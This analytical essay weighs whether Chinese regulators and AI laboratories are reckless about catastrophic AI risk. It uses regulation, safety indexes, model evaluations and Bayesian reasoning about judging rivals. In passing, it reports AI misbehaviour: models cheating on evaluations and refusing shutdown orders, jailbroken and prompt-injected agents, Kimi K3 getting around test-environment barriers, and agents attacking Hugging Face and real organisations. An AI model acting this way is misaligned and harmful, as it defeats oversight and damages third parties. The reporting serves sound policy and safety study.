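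Guo's reply is weak evidence of recklessness, since a cautious government may also refuse to slow down. Many American officials reject a slowdown without thinking of themselves as reckless. Mint also reports that China's internet regulator has updated its AI safety framework, which now stresses monitoring for progress that outruns human control. But the framework is only words unless the regulator makes companies act on it.

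## What Chinese regulators and AI laboratories do about safety

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has enforced binding rules on AI companies since 2023. Most of these rules deal with political content and harm to consumers, and very little in them covers catastrophic risks. Chinese developers therefore largely decide for themselves whether to test their models for risks such as helping users make biological weapons or escaping human control, and most publish little about such testing.

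### What the state requires

Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to assess its security and register it with the authorities. In practice, this covers almost any chatbot. Companies had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Chinese companies delayed chatbots for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished the rules. The delay set them back because they were trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

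The tests are mostly about what a chatbot tells its users. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect that November. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies that want to register have good reason to follow it. Under an earlier version from February 2024, at least 90 per cent of a chatbot's sampled answers had to be acceptable, and it had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it was supposed to refuse. That version also urged developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no tests for these.

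The registration rules also leave a gap that matters for catastrophic risk. They apply only to services for the public in China, so a laboratory can train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it. The regulator might therefore never examine a model that could escape or that an employee could misuse.

The CAC enforces its rules. Tse points out that it removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market in a 2025 campaign. The targets included unregistered services and apps that "undress" people in photographs. The removals are good evidence that the state is willing to pull companies' AI products, but they don't show how it would treat a leading laboratory with a dangerous model.

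China's labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Companies must visibly mark text, images, audio and video made by AI, and add a machine-readable label to the file's metadata. Large Chinese platforms introduced labels when the rules began.

Binding rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, came into force on 15 July 2026. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, they forbid virtual partners for children, although the state still encourages companion services in principle. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, would disable custom human-like agents because of the rules. The danger in question, however, was to users' wellbeing.

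The state has only recently begun asking developers to guard against loss of control. In May 2026 three government bodies, including the CAC, issued a policy on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to The Standard, the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, and names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agents, which Tse believes would be the first in the world.

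The broadest statement of the dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards released the third version under the CAC's guidance on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the 2024 version, the committee wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In 2025, it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first.

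The new version is more practical. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, reports that it discusses models that have cheated on evaluations and refused orders to shut down. The new version recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, and having a person approve risky actions. But the committee defines safety risks very broadly. It counts threats to the state's ideology and other countries' export controls, such as refusals to sell China chips.

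| Measure | Binding? | Evidence that companies act on it | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing, 2023 | Yes, for public services | Delayed launches, products removed | Political content, some consumer harm |
| Labelling, 2025 | Yes | Platforms introduced labels | Fraud and false information |
| Human-like AI services, July 2026 | Yes | ByteDance and Alibaba disabling features | Children and emotional dependence |
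| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Sets duties, but the mandatory standard is still a draft | Too early to tell | Misbehaving agents, including loss of control |
| Safety framework, September 2026 | No | None directly | All of these, plus catastrophic risk |

The framework still matters because its authors also write the standards that regulators later rely on. China's legislature has also added AI safety to the Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the new article promises better risk monitoring without creating binding duties for developers.

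Chinese officials do not seem to think a catastrophe is close. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that humans could lose control of AGI but rated this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The low rating is weak evidence of recklessness, since people may do little to prevent an accident they think improbable without being willing to gamble with lives. But it would leave China badly prepared if the think tank were wrong.

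That view may be changing at the top. Xi spoke of AI "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. This was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. The same commentary expresses doubt that China's leaders mean what Western researchers mean by the phrase, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to politics or cybersecurity. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on meetings with Chinese officials and developers around the conference, found the authorities still concerned mainly with information security and political content, and much less with catastrophic misuse.

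The US government asks for less before release than China does, but its tests deal more directly with catastrophic risks. It has no general registration rule, and the review Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary, though its classified tests are about cyberattacks. The government can also act abruptly. That same month, the Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model, days after the model's release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that regulators in both countries lack the capacity or clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

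### What the developers publish

A frontier safety framework is a company's own policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. At least twelve companies worldwide had one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The main Chinese companies lagged behind the leaders. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. DeepSeek signed the Chinese industry's commitments in December 2024 but was missing from a second round in 2025.

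The best Chinese example is a framework that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, wrote with Concordia AI in 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which a developer should suspend work on a model or its release. The laboratory tested models from several companies for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication, and found that none had crossed a red line. But the laboratory cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba stop if one of their models does. Other outside testing is voluntary too, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a government research academy inviting companies to register for its assessments.

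The most systematic comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using published material up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. The overall score uses the American grading scale, on which 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
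|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

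None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, and all three failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category that includes standard safety tests and user privacy. The institute attributed much of the two Chinese companies' ratings to Chinese regulation rather than to their own initiative. It called leaving extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity".

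The Future of Life Institute's campaigning gives it a reason to find every company inadequate, but no obvious reason to favour either country. One of the reviewers, Yi Zeng, runs a safety institute in Beijing. The index's more serious problem is that it rewards disclosure, so a company that tests thoroughly in private would look much like one that does not test. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey.

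There is some sign that DeepSeek tests its models privately. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that the company was evaluating its models for dangers such as self-replication and cyberattacks. That month DeepSeek also published safety tests of R1 alongside a paper in Nature, but those mainly measured whether the model gave harmful answers.

The Asia Society's contacts said Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as legal compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. Several also argued that American chip controls leave the laboratories with too little computing power for testing. This may be partly true, but the people who say it also want the controls lifted.

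### How Chinese models do in tests

Tests of released models avoid the problem of secrecy because anyone with the model can repeat them. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, published tests of several DeepSeek models. When its staff made plainly malicious requests using a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of them, while the American models used for comparison complied with 8 per cent.

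CAISI also tested how easily an outsider could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

CAISI is not a neutral examiner, because it belongs to a department that promotes American exports. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used its results to declare that American AI dominated. But in a later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which the Chinese model did well. Cisco had also found R1's safeguards very weak in January 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o did almost as badly. American safeguards seem to have improved a great deal before CAISI ran its tests.

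Concordia AI, Tse's Beijing consultancy, uses a different method from CAISI and has the opposite interest, since it has good reason to show Chinese developers in a good light. Its first monitoring report, described in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, covered models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers in the third quarter of 2025. Concordia measured risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, and weighed each model's dangerous abilities against its safeguards. The GPT and Claude models had low risk scores, while the scores of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen models rose and then fell. Concordia therefore also rated the leading American models safer, which makes CAISI's similar result easier to believe.

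The trend since then is mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. A developer may therefore see little point in strengthening them, so weak safeguards alone do not show that it is careless. But because safeguards can be removed and published weights cannot be recalled, the decision to publish the weights matters more.

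CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better at cyberattacks than any earlier open-weight model they had tested. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company's network. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The two institutes judged that K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if someone gave it initial access. According to The Standard, K3 also got around the barriers of a British test environment in the summer of 2026.

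Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk of cyberattacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The company offered to scan open-source software for flaws during the delay.

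This delay is the best single piece of evidence against the claim that Chinese AI developers ignore the dangers. Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, and its business depends on software developers adopting its models before a rival's. A company can gain publicity by announcing that its model is too dangerous to release, as critics often say American laboratories do, but Z.ai could have had that publicity without the delay.

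### American laboratories by the same measures

The three leading American laboratories publish far more about dangerous capabilities than their Chinese competitors do. They have also held back powerful models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and OpenAI limited the use of its strongest cyber capabilities.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. No company it graded scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, and xAI's overall score was lower than those of Z.ai and Alibaba. If lacking an adequate plan for controlling very powerful AI makes Chinese developers reckless, it makes American developers reckless too.

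The worst publicly known AI accidents of 2026 involved American models. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In both cases, the developers, or people working for them, were testing how dangerous the models were when the damage occurred.

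These incidents do not show that American laboratories are more careless than Chinese ones. The American models were more capable, so a similar mistake could do more harm, and both companies disclosed the incidents. Chinese laboratories might have had fewer accidents or only disclosed fewer. A British institute caught Kimi K3 getting around its test barriers, and Moonshot did not answer when Reuters asked about it.

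### Is China racing to AGI?

The belief that Chinese laboratories cut corners often rests on the belief that they are racing to AGI. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach AGI or superintelligence before the United States. He read Chinese policy as mainly about using AI throughout the economy. He thought that American companies and commentators had promoted the story of a race for decisive dominance, and that the story was dangerous because Beijing might come to believe it and start racing.

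Others have since reached similar conclusions. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Kendra Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, describes a decade-long competition in which Beijing wants developing countries to run on Chinese AI and wants Chinese industry to make the best use of it. She thinks this explains why China has tightened regulation, been willing to slow model releases and taken a hard line against importing Nvidia chips. If Beijing expected the first country to build AGI to dominate the world, it would probably want as many of those chips as it could get.

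These sources are not entirely independent. Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote a paper with Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, on technology companies and the "AI race".

The best evidence on the other side comes from the developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all described AGI as their goal. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective, and that September he said it was only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. A commitment of that size is hard to dismiss as marketing, although much of the money would also serve ordinary cloud customers.

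Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is mainly about the state, so the ambitions of Chinese companies do not refute it, though they do make it less reassuring. Companies can race without a government plan, and the government might join in later if they came close to winning. Xi's appearance at the 2026 conference, his first there, suggests that Beijing's interest in AI is growing.

Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but there is no good public evidence that the state is running a crash programme, open or secret, to build it first.

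China may not be careful even if it is not racing to AGI. A country that mainly wants AI in every factory and hospital can still install badly tested systems in them, and can publish models that help criminals abroad. In the safety index, Anthropic, which is at the front of the race, came first, and Mistral, which is far behind, came last. A laboratory may skip tests because of competition, but also because it lacks money or interest, or believes its models are too weak to be dangerous.

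### Findings on the recklessness claim

As of late 2026, the evidence on whether China is reckless with AI supports different conclusions about the state and the developers.

| Part of the claim | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The government lets companies release AI as they like | Contradicted | Registration, testing and removals have delayed or stopped products |
| The government does little to make developers guard against catastrophe | Supported, for now | Binding tests mostly cover content, and the mandatory standard for agents is a draft |
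| Chinese leaders would accept a high risk of catastrophe to get ahead | Undetermined | They have not yet had to choose in public between a large gain and a catastrophic risk |
| Leading Chinese developers publish less testing and have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones | Supported | CAISI, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute agree on the direction |
| Chinese developers ignore the dangers altogether | Contradicted for Z.ai, undetermined for most others | Z.ai delayed its weights, while others may test in private |
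| Chinese developers as a group would take greater risks with AGI than American ones | Undetermined | Practice varies widely within both countries, and nobody has built AGI |

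## Why claims about a rival's attitude to risk are hard to refute

Outsiders know much more about what Chinese AI models can do than about how much danger the models' developers would accept. They can test a model's ability by giving it a mathematics problem, but they have no similar test for developers' attitudes to risk, so they have to infer those attitudes from the developers' choices.

### What outsiders can measure

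Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI models' ability. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, got a similar answer for DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method that psychologists developed for examinations, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), which is one half when the two are equal and rises with the model's ability. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). DeepSeek V4 Pro had about the same estimated ability as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 would solve about three in four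 of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model had an even chance. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that Chinese model with an American one released six months earlier.

These estimates are uncertain too. The tests that DeepSeek chose for itself implied a gap of only two months. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American laboratories often hold back their best models for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, and adds two months to the American lead to account for the difference. Epoch AI also measures the gap between open-weight and closed models, which has averaged four months since January 2026. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so readers can easily mistake this figure for the gap between the countries.

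Percentages make the gap look smaller. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent and called that the lowest on record, although Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) had already reported two per cent. A small percentage gap can still mean a lag of months if the test is too easy to separate the models. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was one percentage point behind Opus 4.6 on graduate-level science questions and 17 points behind it on abstract puzzles.

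Results also depend on which skill testers choose to measure. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten leading American models at coding the visible parts of websites. That same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest models at cyberattacks. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was reporting that the gap might widen to nine months. Most of these disagreements are about a few months, and better tests can narrow them.

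Even so, measurement has not settled the public argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Many believed China was catching up regardless of what the tests showed, because it had more electricity or was attracting scientists home. Qian could check the claim about scientists. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. There is no similar way to measure how much people at a laboratory fear an accident.

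### What one choice reveals

Suppose a laboratory releases a model without spending three months testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A simple decision rule shows why outsiders struggle to tell whether it was careless, confident that the model was weak, or short of money and chips. The laboratory goes ahead if

G > p × C

where G is what it expects to gain by skipping the test, p is the chance it sees of a catastrophe that the test would have prevented, and C is how much it would mind that catastrophe. The numbers in this example are invented.

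| Laboratory | Gain (G) | Perceived chance (p) | Cost (C) | p × C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 10 | 5% | 100 | 5 | Release |
| Confident that its model is weak | 10 | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 | Release |
| Short of money and chips | 80 | 1% | 5,000 | 50 | Release |

All three release the model, so an observer learns only that p × C was smaller than G, not the values of p, C or G.

The differences affect what each laboratory does when a more dangerous model arrives. Suppose that skipping the test is now worth ten times as much to each laboratory, and that all three see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The careless laboratory weighs a gain of 100 against an expected loss of 10 and skips the test. The confident laboratory weighs 100 against 500 and runs the test. The poor laboratory minds a catastrophe just as much as the confident one, but it weighs 800 against 500 and skips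 the test. Enough money and chips would persuade the poor laboratory to test, but not the careless one.

Observing more of a rival's choices may not reveal its attitude to risk. If one laboratory always thinks a catastrophe ten times less likely than another does, but minds it ten times as much, then probability times perceived harm (p × C) is the same for both. Given the same opportunities, they would always make the same choices. To tell them apart, observers would need to know what each believes, perhaps from internal documents, or see what each does when its beliefs change.

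The gain is also hard to observe, because it includes whatever the laboratory or government fears losing to a rival. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Such officials could fear a catastrophe and still accept that risk. The warning applies equally to officials in Washington and Beijing.

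### How far evidence should move a listener

If a listener is 80 per cent sure that a rival is reckless, she puts the odds of recklessness at 4 to 1. When she sees a sign of caution, she should divide those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sign is if the rival is careful than if it is reckless.

Suppose an observer is 80 per cent sure that a rival is reckless, and the rival then invites foreign inspectors into its laboratories. If 40 per cent of careful rivals would do this but only 2 per cent of reckless ones, a careful rival is 20 times as likely to do it. The odds that the rival is reckless fall from 4:1 to 1:5, so the observer should now be about 17 per cent sure of it.

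The rival might instead publish a list of safety principles. Perhaps 90 per cent of careful rivals would do so, but so would 75 per cent of reckless ones, because publishing takes little effort. The ratio is 1.2, so the odds fall only to 3.33, and she should still be about 77 per cent sure that the rival is reckless. It would take eight independent items of that strength to bring her below 50 per cent, and 17 to lower her confidence as much as the inspectors did.

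Pieces of evidence about China's attitude to risk are rarely independent. A speech by Xi, a ministry plan that repeats it and a company pledge that cites the plan are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Someone who hears about all three may feel that she has considered a lot of evidence and hardly changed her mind, and she may be right to have changed it so little.

Evidence about a rival's capability often separates true claims from false ones much better than evidence about its attitude to risk. The satellite photographs that ended fears of a missile gap were convincing because a country with hundreds of large missiles could hardly have hidden nearly all of them.

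A suspicious listener may also treat signs of caution as signs of deceit. If she counts each of the eight weak items as evidence of recklessness, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, she ends up almost 95 per cent sure that the rival is reckless. The political scientist Ole Holsti found similar reasoning in an American secretary of state.

### Dulles and the Soviet troop cut

Holsti's *The Belief System and National Images* (1962) studies John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti collected several thousand of Dulles's public assertions about the Soviet Union and scored them for how hostile, strong and successful they made the country seem, and how good or bad overall. When Dulles saw less Soviet hostility, he also tended to see Soviet weakness or failure, and his overall opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed.

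In May 1956, Moscow announced it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed this to economic need and suggested the men might go to work on more dangerous weapons. An increase in the Soviet army would presumably have alarmed him too. Holsti described Dulles as assuming the "inherent bad faith" of his opponent and therefore seeing friendly acts only as weakness or cunning. Team B later explained Soviet caution in much the same way.

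Dulles could fit any Soviet act, friendly or hostile, to his opinion of the Soviets, so he would probably have kept that opinion even if it had been false. Holsti did not show that Dulles was wrong about the troop cut. Khrushchev did want more workers for industry and did mean to rely more on nuclear missiles. Public statements are also an imperfect guide to what a secretary of state thinks in private.

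Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an enemy's intentions in Britain before the Second World War and in the United States under Carter and during Reagan's second term. She found that leaders gave most weight to vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, and to information that fit their existing theories. Intelligence agencies relied more on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to track. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev partly through meeting him, while intelligence analysts, who still saw a huge Soviet arsenal, changed their minds more slowly. Carter's advisers disagreed about the same Soviet moves in Africa, which Zbigniew Brzezinski saw as a strategy of expansion and Cyrus Vance saw as mostly opportunism.

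Americans could misjudge Chinese AI by relying on technical data or on personal ties between leaders. An analyst with good data on chips and test scores may take a narrowing gap with the US as a sign of recklessness, though a laboratory can make fast progress and still be careful. A president who gets on well with Xi may trust a promise that nobody can check.

### Explaining away Chinese caution

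In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent sounded rather like Dulles when he attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to America's lead. Other signs of Chinese caution can be explained in similar ways, and some of those explanations are good.

Censorship does not easily explain why China banned virtual partners for children, or why officials told developers to guard against agents they cannot control. Sceptics often dismiss Chinese AI rules as censorship, and they have some reason to. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by "AI safety", but accepts that Beijing can act quickly against chatbots that create emotional dependence.

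Pledges are even easier to dismiss, as propaganda. The seventeen Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in 2024 gave up little, and ignoring one such pledge is only a small mistake, but ignoring twenty independent ones would be a large mistake because together they would be stronger evidence than the inspectors in the example. It is also reasonable to doubt that Xi means what Western researchers mean by "loss of control". But if someone raises that doubt about every Chinese statement, nothing Chinese leaders say can count as an expression of concern.

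Restraint can look like a shortage of chips. Ahmed reports that Z.ai has been delaying releases because it does not have enough chips, and a sceptic could explain its decision to withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 the same way. A shortage explains that decision poorly, because the model was already finished and other people could have run the published weights on their own chips. A commercial motive is more plausible, since people who cannot download a model may have to pay Z.ai to use it.

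An alternative explanation deserves more weight if it predicts something else observers can check. If a chip shortage is causing Z.ai's delays, the delays should end when the company gets more chips. If the company is protecting sales, it should also hold back models that pose little danger.

### The reassuring view

People who believe that China takes catastrophic risk seriously can protect their view in the same way. If Chinese companies publish no tests for dangerous abilities, perhaps they test in private. If their safeguards are weak, perhaps American export controls have left them too few chips for safety work. If Beijing is unenthusiastic about a slowdown, perhaps it distrusts Washington. Any of these explanations may be true, but someone who accepts them all without evidence makes the claim that China is cautious as hard to refute as Dulles made the claim of Soviet bad faith.

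Public calm in China is poor evidence that its laboratories are safe. Wang cites a KPMG survey in which 69 per cent of respondents in China said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. She warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value, because the government censors critics and has dismantled most of the independent groups that might organise them. The same repression makes accidents harder to discover, so a lack of known scandals at Chinese laboratories is weak evidence that there have been none. Insiders exposed OpenAI's broken promise about computing power, but Chinese employees would take a much greater risk by talking to journalists.

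Expressions of concern are weak evidence of caution when conduct does not change. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as voicing concern about AI while racing to build more powerful models. If Chinese laboratories rush their models out, as ChinaTalk suggests, that is some evidence of carelessness, though a laboratory may also hurry because it needs customers or thinks its model harmless.

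Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but they limit this doubt to what China says and does "in public". They add that AI development is not yet as secret as the nuclear arms race was. This relative openness is evidence against a large hidden programme and weaker evidence against a small one, but it does not show how careful either programme would be.

### Observations that would separate the two views

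People on both sides could say now what evidence would change their minds, which would make it harder to explain that evidence away later.

| If this happens | Evidence of caution | Evidence of recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| A leading Chinese model shows a catastrophic ability in tests | The developer or regulator holds it back for months and loses business | The developer releases it without new protections |
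| Chinese laboratories get many more chips | They greatly expand tests for dangerous abilities | They use almost all the chips for training and customers |
| A serious AI accident occurs in any country | Chinese laboratories tighten their own controls and delay similar systems | They carry on as before |
| China's mandatory standard for AI agents takes effect | It includes tests for loss of control, and the regulator penalises a large company that fails | It covers mainly political content, or leading companies ignore it without penalty |
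| A dangerous system escapes from a Chinese laboratory | Beijing warns other governments before they find out | Beijing hides the escape until someone leaks it |
| Outsiders repeat the safety tests that Chinese companies publish | They get similar results, including the unflattering ones | They find that the companies left out serious failures |

A shortage of chips is one of the most common excuses for thin safety work, and an increase in supply would test it. A serious accident would help to distinguish the careless laboratory from the confident one in the earlier example, because it should raise everyone's estimate of the danger. The confident laboratory, which skipped tests because it thought a catastrophe unlikely, should then become more careful, while the careless one, which did not much mind a catastrophe, would have little reason to.

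Some tests of a rival's attitude to risk are much more informative if they come out one way than the other. In the example of the inspectors, 60 per cent of careful rivals and 98 per cent of reckless ones would refuse to admit them. A refusal is therefore only about 1.6 times as probable from a reckless rival, and it would raise the listener's belief that the rival is reckless from 80 per cent to 87 per cent. Admitting the inspectors would lower that belief to 17 per cent. An advocate who treats a refusal as proof of recklessness gives it far too much weight.

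American laboratories need to face the same tests, because Chinese failures alone would not show that China is the more reckless of the two.

The standard for agents may produce the first of these results, since officials are already drafting it. A test of how Chinese leaders weigh a large advantage against a large danger may not come until they have a system powerful enough to create both.

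## How interested advocacy changes what people believe about a rival

Until Chinese leaders have to make such a choice, Americans will judge those leaders' attitude to risk largely from what other people say about it, and many of those people have a stake in the answer. Advocates can mislead an audience without lying. They can pass on only the evidence that helps them, repeat it until it seems better supported than it is, rely on information nobody else can check, and ally with groups that have other reasons to promote the same threat.

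### Selective reporting

Suppose there are ten reports on how carefully Chinese laboratories handle danger, five alarming and five reassuring. Each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, which makes it 1.5 times as likely to be right as wrong. A listener who starts out undecided and hears all ten should stay undecided, because the two sets cancel out. If she hears only from an advocate who passes on the alarming ones, each report multiplies the odds she puts on the laboratories being reckless by 1.5.

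| What the listener hears | Odds that China is reckless | Her belief |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reports | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Only the five alarming reports | 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| The same five again, as if they were new | 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1 | 98% |

The advocate has quoted honest reports accurately, but the listener goes wrong by treating them as a fair sample. If she knew that there were ten reports and that he would pass on every alarming one, she could work out that the other five were reassuring and keep her estimate of the chance that China is reckless at 50 per cent. If she knew only that he had ten to choose from and would show her five alarming ones if he could, she should raise her estimate to 69 per cent, because he would find at least five 83 per cent of the time if China were reckless but only 37 per cent of the time if it were careful.

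More research can make a listener's error worse if she hears only the alarming reports. If Chinese laboratories are in fact careful, about four reports in ten will be alarming by mistake, and a listener who hears only those four will be 84 per cent confident that the laboratories are reckless. With a hundred reports, she will hear about forty alarming ones and be practically certain of the same false conclusion.

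*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), by James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner, presents a model of industrial propaganda based on the tobacco companies. Scientists in the model compare a familiar option with a new one that is slightly better, share their results and revise their beliefs. Policymakers do no experiments. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that happen to favour the worse option. The scientists can correctly conclude that the new option is better while the policymakers become confident that it is worse.

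The propagandist in the model did best when studies were small, because small studies give misleading results more often. If the new option works 60 per cent of the time, a trial with ten patients will show it working less than half the time about once in six trials. A trial with a hundred patients will do so about once in sixty. Evidence about a Chinese laboratory's attitude to danger is usually like a small study, since it consists of an interview, a leaked remark or a single release decision. Policymakers in the model did better when they listened to more scientists directly, and that is the obvious remedy here too.

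OpenAI's 2025 submission cited Cisco's test of DeepSeek's safeguards but left out that OpenAI's own GPT-4o had done almost as badly. Someone who wanted China to look careful could report just as selectively by describing Z.ai's decision to delay releasing its model's weights and leaving out the company's failing grade for risk assessment.

### Repetition mistaken for confirmation

In the last row of the table, the listener encounters the same five reports again, perhaps in a think-tank paper and then in a senator's speech, and mistakes them for new ones. The repeats should not change her belief, because she has already counted those reports.

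People are bad at discounting repetition from a single source, even when they can see the source. In experiments that Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues published in 2007, participants judged an opinion more common in a group when they read it three times from the same member than when they read it once. In politics the common source is harder to see, as when later documents cite a commission's finding as if it were settled.

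Transformer describes a website called stopsb1047.com, which Andreessen Horowitz paid for during the fight over California's safety bill. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged people to contact their state assembly members. A member who received a hundred such messages would have learned that a hundred people cared enough to write, but she would have heard the same argument each time about whether the bill would help China.

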